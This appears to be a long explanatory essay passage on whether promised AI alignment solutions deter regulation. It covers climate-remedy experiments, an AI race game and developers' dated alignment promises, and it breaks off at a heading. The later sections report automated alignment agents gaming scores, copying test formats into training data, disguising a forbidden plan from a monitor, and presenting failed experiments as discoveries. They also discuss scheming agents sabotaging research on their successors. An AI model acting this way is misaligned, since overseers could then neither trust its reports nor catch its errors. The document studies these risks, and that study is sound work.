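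The example leaves out competition, rival states and the difference between what a regulator believes and what it says. It also assumes that restriction removes all the risk. If restriction removed only half, it would save at most 50 at a cost of 40, and the regulator would abandon it whenever the promised solution had more than a 20% chance of working. That threshold falls as restriction becomes less effective.

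### The Climb to Armageddon argument

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) that some safety measures may increase existential risk even if they work as intended. They start from three premises: AI systems will eventually fail, more powerful systems can be expected to do more harm when they fail, and safety measures tend to let systems become more powerful before they fail. If all three are true, the measures do more harm than good in expectation.

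The conclusion resembles Trammell's, but it doesn't assume a developer who weighs benefits against drawbacks. A system with poor safeguards fails early, while it is still weak, whereas one with good safeguards stays in use and grows. Guest and colleagues reason similarly when they remark that the early failure of Microsoft's Bing chatbot warned people and did little harm.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider three kinds of reply:

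- *Optimism* denies that failure is inevitable, because safety measures might become good enough to prevent it.
- *Mitigation* accepts that systems will fail and holds that safety measures can reduce the damage when they do.
- *Holism* objects to judging safety measures in isolation from the larger situation in which AI systems operate.

They think that all three face difficulties, which they call Bottlenecking, the Perfection Barrier and Equilibrium Fluctuation. The last two reflect a common worry that even a very good safeguard will fail if it has to hold for long enough, and that a single slip in the balance between dangerous systems and whatever keeps them in check is enough to cause harm. They conclude that the argument is surprisingly robust, and that this is a reason to re-examine the assumptions behind AI safety work.

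A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the premise that failure is inevitable. Suppose that a system can fail only once, and that failure does 1 unit of harm in the first year, 2 units in the second, and so on. With a 50% chance of failure each year, the expected harm is 2. If safety measures cut the chance to 10%, failure comes after ten years on average and the expected harm rises to 10. But if the danger ends after five years, perhaps because researchers have found a lasting solution, the expected harm is 1.8 without the safety measures and 1.1 with them. In this example, the measures reduce expected harm if the danger lasts seven years or less and increase it if the danger lasts eight years or more.

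The argument is therefore strongest against measures that postpone failure without bringing a permanent solution closer. Gan assumes the opposite of the argument's first premise. His model includes no danger after the labs have built their most advanced system, so safety research looks much better in it. No available evidence settles which assumption is right, because nobody has yet built the systems in question.

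Restriction could also defeat the argument, but in a different way from the three replies. If a law limited how powerful systems may become, safety measures could no longer make a failure more harmful by allowing systems to grow beyond that limit. In the calculation, if the harm stays at its first-year level of 1, safety measures lower the expected harm unless failure is certain, in which case it is 1 with or without them.

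## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to promised remedies

Experimenters can observe how people respond to a remedy, which mathematical models have to assume. Most of the relevant experiments are about climate change. Researchers typically tell only one of two groups about a remedy such as carbon removal, then compare how willing the groups are to cut emissions.

### Information about climate remedies

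Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, surveyed 984 American adults online and gave them information about different forms of removal. Kim Wolske, one of the researchers, told EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, that the result could have gone either way. Learning that carbon needs to be removed from the air might show people how serious climate change is and increase their support for cutting emissions, or they might see removal as the solution and support cuts less.

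The team found an indirect deterrent effect. Learning about certain kinds of carbon removal made climate change seem less threatening, which reduced support for mitigation policies. Researchers estimate this kind of effect by multiplying the link between the information and perceived threat by the link between perceived threat and policy support. The product can be clearly negative even when average support hardly differs between groups, because the same information may raise support in some other way. The finding therefore identifies a way deterrence could work, but does not by itself establish how much support falls overall.

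The same researchers later ran two more experiments, varying whether people also read about heat waves, floods and other effects of climate change. A University of Michigan summary from CLOSUP is headlined *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support*, but its text describes the results as mixed.

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, found that learning about aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, did not reduce people's efforts to cut emissions and may have increased them. All 658 participants, who came from a German online panel, read a text about climate change. One group also read about aerosol injection and its risks and benefits. Another group read an equally long extra text about future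 climate change, so that the researchers could check that any effect came from the subject and not from the extra reading. Each participant then received €10 to keep or spend on carbon offsets, which cost €1 each and would each prevent 50 kg of carbon dioxide emissions.

People who had read only the basic text bought 4.0 offsets on average, those with the longer climate text bought 4.2, and those who had read about aerosol injection bought 4.6. These differences could be due to chance. After Merk and colleagues adjusted for attitudes, education and other characteristics, reading about aerosol injection raised purchases by about 0.8 offsets, a statistically significant increase. But the adjustment is open to doubt because participants answered the attitude questions, such as whether they felt morally obliged to help, after reading the texts, which may have changed their answers. The unadjusted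 averages are safer to rely on, and they are compatible with anything from about 0.1 fewer offsets to 1.3 more. This is evidence against a large reduction, but it doesn't establish an increase.

Even participants who thought aerosol injection would work did not buy fewer offsets. Merk and colleagues suspect that many people found the technology frightening and bought offsets to make its use less likely. If so, the result may not apply to remedies that sound harmless. Most promised AI solutions, such as better alignment or automatic software repair, resemble carbon removal more than aerosol injection in this respect.

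In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner ran a much larger test with about 340,000 people on Facebook. They measured whether people would support a large American environmental organisation after seeing messages about sunlight reflection or carbon removal. The messages mostly had little or no effect in either direction.

### Workshops with climate specialists

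For *Attractions of delay*, McLaren, Willis and colleagues held nine workshops in 2018 and 2019, mostly with specialists instead of the general public. The 66 participants were 21 academics, 15 people from industry or consultancy, 11 from campaign groups or unions, 10 students, 5 people from policy-making bodies and 4 from the media. Each group discussed an imagined future in three steps: carbon removal seems very promising in 2020, its results are disappointing in 2030, and by 2050 it is clear how removal held back emission cuts.

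Most participants accepted that this could happen, and those who started out sceptical often changed their minds during the discussion. They expected exaggerated promises particularly for methods that need little upfront money or whose results are hard to monitor. One participant doubted that a leader like Donald Trump would need an excuse for inaction, in which case the promise of removal would not deter any action. The recommendations included separate government targets for removal and emission cuts, so that more of one could not justify less of the other.

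The workshops produced no effect size. They had no comparison group, and every scenario stipulated that deterrence would occur. People who spend a session discussing how something came about are likely to find it more plausible. McLaren and colleagues also suggest that sceptics' objections can be expressions of deterrence, such as the claims that the world needs both removal and emission cuts and will therefore get both, or that someone would step in before things got so bad. If agreement and disagreement both support the hypothesis, the workshops cannot count against it. They are more useful as a source of ideas about how deterrence might work.

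### Why attitudes need not predict policy

A government can weaken a climate policy without any change in public opinion. Ministers and companies may use a promised remedy as an excuse even if most voters have never heard of it. Merk and colleagues note that their result does not rule this out, since policymakers or interest groups might reduce their efforts even if individuals do not. Only 5 of the 66 workshop participants worked in policy-making bodies.

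Conversely, support for a policy may fall without affecting the law, because people care more about other issues when they vote or because support was high enough to survive the loss. Survey respondents also give up nothing by saying they support a tax or a ban. The offset purchases avoid this problem, but buying an offset is a private act, not a vote for a rule that binds everyone.

Survey texts also differ from real promises. Participants usually read one short description, often written to be balanced, and answer a few minutes later. Legislators may hear about a technology for years from people who profit from it. A null result from a balanced text is therefore weak evidence about the effect of sustained lobbying.

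### A race game with three levels of risk

In AI, the closest experiment on how developers respond to danger is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. Two players each take the role of a company in a race to develop a technology. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also pays more in the round itself:

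| Choices in a round | First player earns | Second player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 | 1 |
| First Unsafe, second Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Both Unsafe | 2 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who has gone furthest wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie get half each. A winner, but not a loser, may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, someone who wins after choosing Unsafe half the time has a 30% chance of losing everything.

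Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players, starting from the second round:

| Maximum risk | Players | Players from South Africa | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 69% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 23% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 43% | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. The researchers also predicted that players' general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between six gambles, would be related to how they played, but found no such relationship.

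The experimenters added the 10% version later, after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Players in it chose Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often. This difference was significant in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that allowed for players' backgrounds and for the dependence between two players in a pair. The three versions were also run in different months, with very different mixes of nationalities, so the lower risk may not have caused the difference.

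The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. In a regression that treats each influence separately, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This finding is not entirely secure, because the effect was smaller and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in another model that gives each pair its own baseline.

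The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, a larger lead tended to go with slightly higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han present the results on rivals and race position as exploratory and warn that these results don't establish cause and effect.

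### What the race game implies for deterrence

If developers respond more to their rivals than to the level of risk, a safety advance should make them only slightly more reckless. The experimenters do not calculate the size of this effect, but the rates of Unsafe play allow a rough estimate. A winner who chose Unsafe as often as the average player would face a setback risk of about 33% in the 60% version and 6.4% in the 10% version. If players had not changed their behaviour at the lower risk, the 6.4% would have been 5.6%. Extra risk-taking therefore cancelled only about 3% of the safety gain, compared with roughly 26% to 34% in Gan's model of competing AI companies.

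The same insensitivity would also make warnings less effective. In a simplified version of the game with four strategies, always choosing Unsafe is an equilibrium at 10% and 60%, but at 90% the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Players still chose Unsafe more than half the time at 90%. If developers behave like this, the commenter on Trammell's post was right that they have little restraint to relax, and deterrence would matter mainly among legislators and regulators.

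A developer who believes that a solution is coming might still speed up the whole race, because others might copy its pace without sharing the belief. The experiment did not test this, because players knew the exact risk and received no promise of a solution. It also left out harm to anyone but the winner, and real developers might be more cautious or less cautious than Prolific users competing for £2.

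### Whether one worry about AI displaces another

Critics of research on existential risk have long argued that stories about AI destroying humanity distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim with a design that researchers could adapt to study deterrence. The three experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

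Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The main evidence that they distract from those harms came from the second experiment, where people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance.

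The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the result as support for the claim in its title. But the result doesn't show that remedies and restrictions are complements, because a promised solution, unlike a second danger, gives people a reason to think the original danger has shrunk.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the experiments as evidence that discussion of existential risk does not distract individuals from present harms, but considers its effects on funding, political agendas and regulators' attention unsettled. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at policy and public debate more directly and concludes that attention to present harms has not fallen, and has in some cases grown, alongside discussion of existential risk. This trend has no control group for comparison,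 so attention to present harms might have grown even faster without that discussion.

### Public support for restricting AI

Support for regulation is broad. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in seven countries in which respondents chose between regulatory packages with randomly varied features. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for safety held in every country. But a respondent could prefer safer AI and still want development to continue, so this preference isn't the same as support for a pause.

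*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a nationally representative 2023 survey of Americans that asked about slowing AI development and banning advanced AI. It found broad support for regulation.

In both surveys, people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to favour regulation. This matches the second link in Campbell-Arvai and colleagues' account of carbon removal, where people who feel less threatened support mitigation less. For AI, the first link would be that hearing about a promised alignment solution makes AI seem less risky. If both links are causal, such promises would reduce support for restriction. But neither survey tested the first link, and the second is only a correlation, which could also arise because people who already dislike regulation play down the risks.

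In the American survey data, people who trusted AI companies and AI technologies more were less inclined to support restrictions, as one would expect if companies' assurances weakened that support. But in the seven-country data, trust in technology firms was not significantly related to support for regulation.

### An experiment that would test deterrence in AI

No known experiment has tested whether telling people about alignment progress, safety assurances or defensive AI changes their support for regulation or a pause. The closest is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the American public. Respondents imagined working at a technology company and believing that its largest model had developed subjective experience. Some were told that safeguards against painful experiences were in place, some were told that there were none, and some were told nothing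 about safeguards. They then rated their support for the project. These safeguards would protect the AI rather than the public, and the survey measured support for a company's project rather than a law, but the three conditions would be easy to adapt.

A direct test could start by giving all participants the same account of the dangers of frontier AI. Otherwise, a text about alignment might alarm people who had never heard that AI could be misaligned, and the experimenter could not separate the effect of learning about the danger from the effect of reading about the remedy. One group would then read that researchers expect to solve alignment within five years. A second would read the same forecast with reasons it might fail, and a third would read about defensive technology. The control group would read an equally long text about AI that mentioned no remedy.

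The main outcome should be support for a particular restriction with a stated drawback, such as a licence requirement for large training runs that would delay new medical uses of AI by two years. Participants could also divide a small sum between a group that campaigns for the restriction and an unrelated charity. Questions about perceived risk should come after these choices to avoid influencing them. The experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small but could matter in a close vote.

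Some weeks later, the experimenters could tell participants that the promised solution had missed its date, then measure whether support for the restriction returned to the control group's level. This would show whether the promise lowered support only temporarily or continued to do so after it failed.

Even a clear result would describe only how the public responds. Legislative staff, regulators and company executives would be better participants, though harder to recruit in large numbers. Experimenters could have them draft or amend a licensing rule instead of asking for their opinions, giving only some of them a briefing on expected alignment progress, and compare how strict the drafts were.

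## The record of promised alignment solutions: what was promised and what arrived

A briefing on expected alignment progress could draw on real promises, because AI developers have announced several with dates attached.

| Developer | Promise | Announced | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2023 | July 2027 |
| Anthropic | Interpretability that reliably detects most problems in a model | April 2025 | 2027 |
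| OpenAI | An automated AI research "intern" | Autumn 2025 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Autumn 2025 | March 2028 |

By 7 October 2026, only the deadline for the research intern had passed. If these promises deterred restrictions on AI, whether that did harm depends on whether developers keep them.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team whose goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, could arrive within the decade, and admitted that it had no way to control such a system. Its existing method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, depends on people being able to judge a model's answers,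 and people can't reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are.

The announcement was more cautious than its headline goal suggested. OpenAI wrote that it was "not guaranteed to succeed" and that managing the risks would also take new institutions for governance, so it did not offer the research as a replacement for restriction. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that to succeed, the team would have to convince machine-learning and safety researchers that it had solved the problem. If the team could not reach very high confidence in its solution, OpenAI hoped the findings would at least help others plan.

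OpenAI also pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company never gave the team anything close to this amount. Half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work told him that it got far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Tech Brew relays a later *New Yorker* report that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

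The pledge was ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total, so a small share of current compute would not prove that OpenAI had broken the pledge. But Kahn's sources compared the team's allocation with the July 2023 total and still found it far too small. OpenAI could in theory have made up the difference by providing most of the compute in the fourth year, but the team did not last that long.

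The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports part of the anonymous account. Most of Kahn's sources said the compute shortages were worst after November 2023. Sutskever voted that month to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost much of his influence once Altman returned. Another source thought the shortages had existed from the beginning.

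The team did publish research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. After Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that relied more on rigorous testing of models under development and less on theoretical work for much more powerful ones. This differs from the project OpenAI had announced, though it may well be a sensible way to do safety research.

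The four-year goal isn't due until July 2027. With ten months left, OpenAI acknowledged in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to recursive self-improvement with aligned systems. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. A company that had solved the alignment of superintelligence would presumably know how to do this safely. OpenAI might still succeed by the deadline, but this admission makes that look unlikely.

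### Anthropic's interpretability target

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model from the numbers it computes. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This would help because a deceptive model may behave well during tests. Amodei compares asking such a model about its intentions to asking a man whether he is a terrorist.

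Most of the artificial neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated words and ideas. Researchers can use a method called a sparse autoencoder to find features, which are combinations of neurons that each correspond to a single recognisable concept. They can then strengthen a feature and watch what changes. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers have also traced circuits, which are groups of features that act in sequence. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the Dallas feature activates the Texas feature, which together with the "capital" feature activates the one for Austin.

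Amodei acknowledged that much remained to be done. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, of which 30 million would be at most 3%. Researchers had traced only a few circuits by hand and expected there to be millions. In a more practical test, one group at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and several other groups tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

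The 2027 target will be hard to check. The organisers could tell whether the other groups had found the planted flaw because they knew what it was. Nobody has a complete list of the problems in a real model, so nobody can directly measure whether a tool finds most of them. Anthropic could plant many different flaws and count how many its tools detect, but the result would carry over to real models only if natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. The date is also unclear, since "by 2027" could mean before the year begins, less than three months from now, or before it ends.

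Amodei also said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models, an "MRI for AI". In the same essay he wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts are right, the full diagnostic tool will arrive at least three years after the systems it is most needed for. Amodei saw this problem and called for faster research. He also favoured controls on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of a year or two would give democracies time to improve interpretability before they built the most powerful systems.

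### How automated alignment research is meant to work

OpenAI's four-year plan did not rely on its 25 or so researchers solving the whole problem themselves. They were to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use large amounts of compute to run it at scale. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a general version of this plan, drawing on proposals by Leike, Joe Carlsmith and Josh Clymer. It has these steps:

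1. Developers build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and search for ways to make a model misbehave. They check that the agents are not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Human researchers and many copies of the agent work out how to align the next, slightly more capable model. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming.
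3. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy that model. It then joins the research on its own successor.
4. With each generation, people hand over more of the work. Once the agents outperform humans at every relevant task, they take over the main responsibility for the research.

An obvious objection is that the plan needs an aligned AI to begin with. If the first agent is scheming, it can sabotage the research on its successor, and people will rely on evidence from an agent they should not trust.

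Leike replies that people need to align only the next generation of models, which can then help align the generation after that. He considers this a much easier problem than aligning a superintelligence directly. OpenAI's choice of a roughly human-level researcher fits this reasoning, since people have a better chance of checking the work of a system no smarter than they are. The company also planned to use other AI systems to help people evaluate difficult work, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal patterns. It would test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the methods detected them.

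This reply makes the first step more plausible, but the plan has many steps. If each generation's safety assessment independently has a 95% chance of being right, the probability that ten in a row are right is only about 60%. The developers' assessments would need to become more reliable as the systems became harder to understand.

### Errors that nobody intends

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if no agent ever schemes. Some research tasks are easy to check, such as proving a theorem or making a program run, but others require judgements that people tend to get wrong, such as whether good behaviour in a test means a much more powerful model will behave well in use. Agents trained on these flawed judgements will learn to make flawed ones too.

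Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training an agent to win people's approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested. Later, agents might base their safety claims on arguments that no human can follow.

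Individually sound results can also add up to a false conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that all three rest on the same mistaken assumption and fail together, the model gets through about 5% of the time, or fifty times as often, even though each test's miss rate is still 10%. Agents that share the same training and data are especially likely to share mistaken assumptions, so an assessment built on thousands of their experiments may look much stronger than it is.

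In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but a developer who trusts a mistaken alignment assessment could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with a case in which humans and agents fail to find a solution and know it. Only the second case would trigger a conditional restriction, because people could see the failure.

They do not conclude that the plan is hopeless. One possible way forward is to train agents on tasks that people can check, then predict how well the agents will do on tasks that people can't. Another is to break difficult judgements into parts that people can check. Neither works well enough yet, and the second has no good way to handle evidence whose errors are correlated.

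### What automated researchers have achieved on measurable problems

In 2026 developers began to publish evidence on how well AI agents do alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether language models could speed up alignment work as they already speed up the development of their successors. The agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, the subject of the OpenAI team's 2023 experiments. Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

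A larger test followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a separate AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agent then received a score, shared it with the other agents, and tried again.

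A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. For example, a method that raised a model's honesty from 40% of cases to 70% closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five public tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if any one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

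| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed by best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a loophole in the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Answering a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group affect the answer | 60% |
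| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The gains also appeared on tests that the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results make it less likely that the agents had only found tricks for raising particular scores.

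Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. For three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

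The comparison favoured the agents because they could test a method, learn from the result and try again, while the human researchers submitted their ideas without testing them. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well partly by luck. On deception, Anthropic contrasts the agents' 82% with an average of 20% for six human proposals, but also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods cheaply and people refine them. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the human researchers were paid $150.

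Another experiment came closer to the plan in which each generation of models aligns the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the behaviour of an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is impressive for a method that used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

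Agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, copying the format of the tests into training data, or disguising a forbidden plan from the monitor. Chen and colleagues did not report any method from these attempts as a success. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not. OpenAI likewise cautioned in September that more capable systems "can become harder to monitor". If written reasoning stops revealing cheating, developers will lose one of their better ways to decide whether to trust an automated researcher.

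Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They point out that agents have no target to optimize when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it. The problems that Bowkis and colleagues consider most dangerous may have no reliable score.

### What happened when the research question was open

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to improve. The questions came from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the structure and controllability of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to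 a certain kind of model have changed. The agents, which also ran on Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and the amount of experimental work, and they found a few minor results interesting. But the agents gave up on their best ideas after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as discoveries. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Another tried a few unsuccessful methods and concluded that no method of that kind could work, which its reviewer called a "huge leap".

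When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, even though their own reviews still recommended rejection. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw almost all the same failings.

Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers knew AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms, and Kirgis and colleagues describe both papers as clear rejections. In a survey before the experiment, their collaborators had given the agents a median 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

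Because the same model performed so well for Chen and colleagues, the difference probably lies mostly in the tasks and the help the agents received. Opus 4.8 could find useful training methods in hours when it had a number to improve and quick feedback, but it did poorly when it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. Automated alignment research would eventually have to do both. The reviewers in this experiment had spent months on the same questions before they saw the agents' work, so they were better prepared to spot mistakes than anyone would be if agents did research that no human had already done.

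### OpenAI's research intern and the researcher due in 2028

The Information reported in 2025 that Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as OpenAI's chief scientist, expected AI to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the intern stage, by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

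This is the only promise in the table that a developer says it has kept on time, though the claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements. In the preceding six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. Both findings are consistent with the claim, because OpenAI's definition leaves people to choose and direct the research. They also fit the results of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents did worst at choosing a direction.

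Reaching the intern stage is little evidence of progress on alignment. In 2023 OpenAI set out to build an automated alignment researcher. The automated AI researcher it now expects by March 2028 would work on making models more capable as well as on aligning them. OpenAI says it is pursuing this partly because such a system could help solve alignment, but it gives no figure for how much of the agents' current work goes to that purpose. It also warns that people cannot assume safety will keep pace. OpenAI could therefore build its automated researcher on time and still not solve alignment.

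Chen and colleagues see a related difficulty. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour. Some alignment failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and each attempt to correct them would take much longer. Capability research usually gets quicker feedback, so automation could speed it up more than alignment research.

### Whether alignment work speeds AI up

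Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and technology, argues that practical alignment work accelerates AI because it makes AI easier to sell. Businesses have little use for a chatbot that insults customers or ignores their instructions. His argument is a market version of Guest and colleagues' relative progress problem. If Nielsen is right, developers can deliver a good deal of alignment and still bring about more dangerous systems sooner.

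Amodei's essay partly supports this, although he uses the point to argue for interpretability. He notes that companies avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because they can't set firm limits on its behaviour. The law also rules it out for some mortgage decisions because lenders must be able to explain them. Better interpretability would open these markets, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use it to gain a commercial advantage.

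Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, has defended that research against this kind of criticism. He regards it as a natural first step towards methods that could still work when people cannot judge a model's answers unaided. He also thinks companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. In his view, holding the research back would have slowed commercial progress for a while, but people would have underestimated what AI could do, and progress would later have caught up more abruptly.

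OpenAI's 2023 plan supports Christiano's first point, since it started from the limits of human feedback and proposed using AI systems to help people evaluate difficult work. His second point is harder to test because nobody can observe how the past few years would have gone without human feedback. It depends on how long companies would have needed to find a substitute, and on whether governments and safety researchers would have used the delay well. A delay of a few months would mean that alignment research didn't accelerate AI very much, while a delay of several years would make Nielsen's objection serious.

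The argument also applies more strongly to some alignment work than others. Training a model to follow instructions directly increases its value. A test that reveals a hidden tendency to deceive may instead delay a release, at least until the developer corrects the problem. Automated researchers could advance either alignment or capabilities, because an agent that can improve a model's honesty score by trying hundreds of training methods can probably improve the model's coding score in a similar way.

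### Which promises have failed

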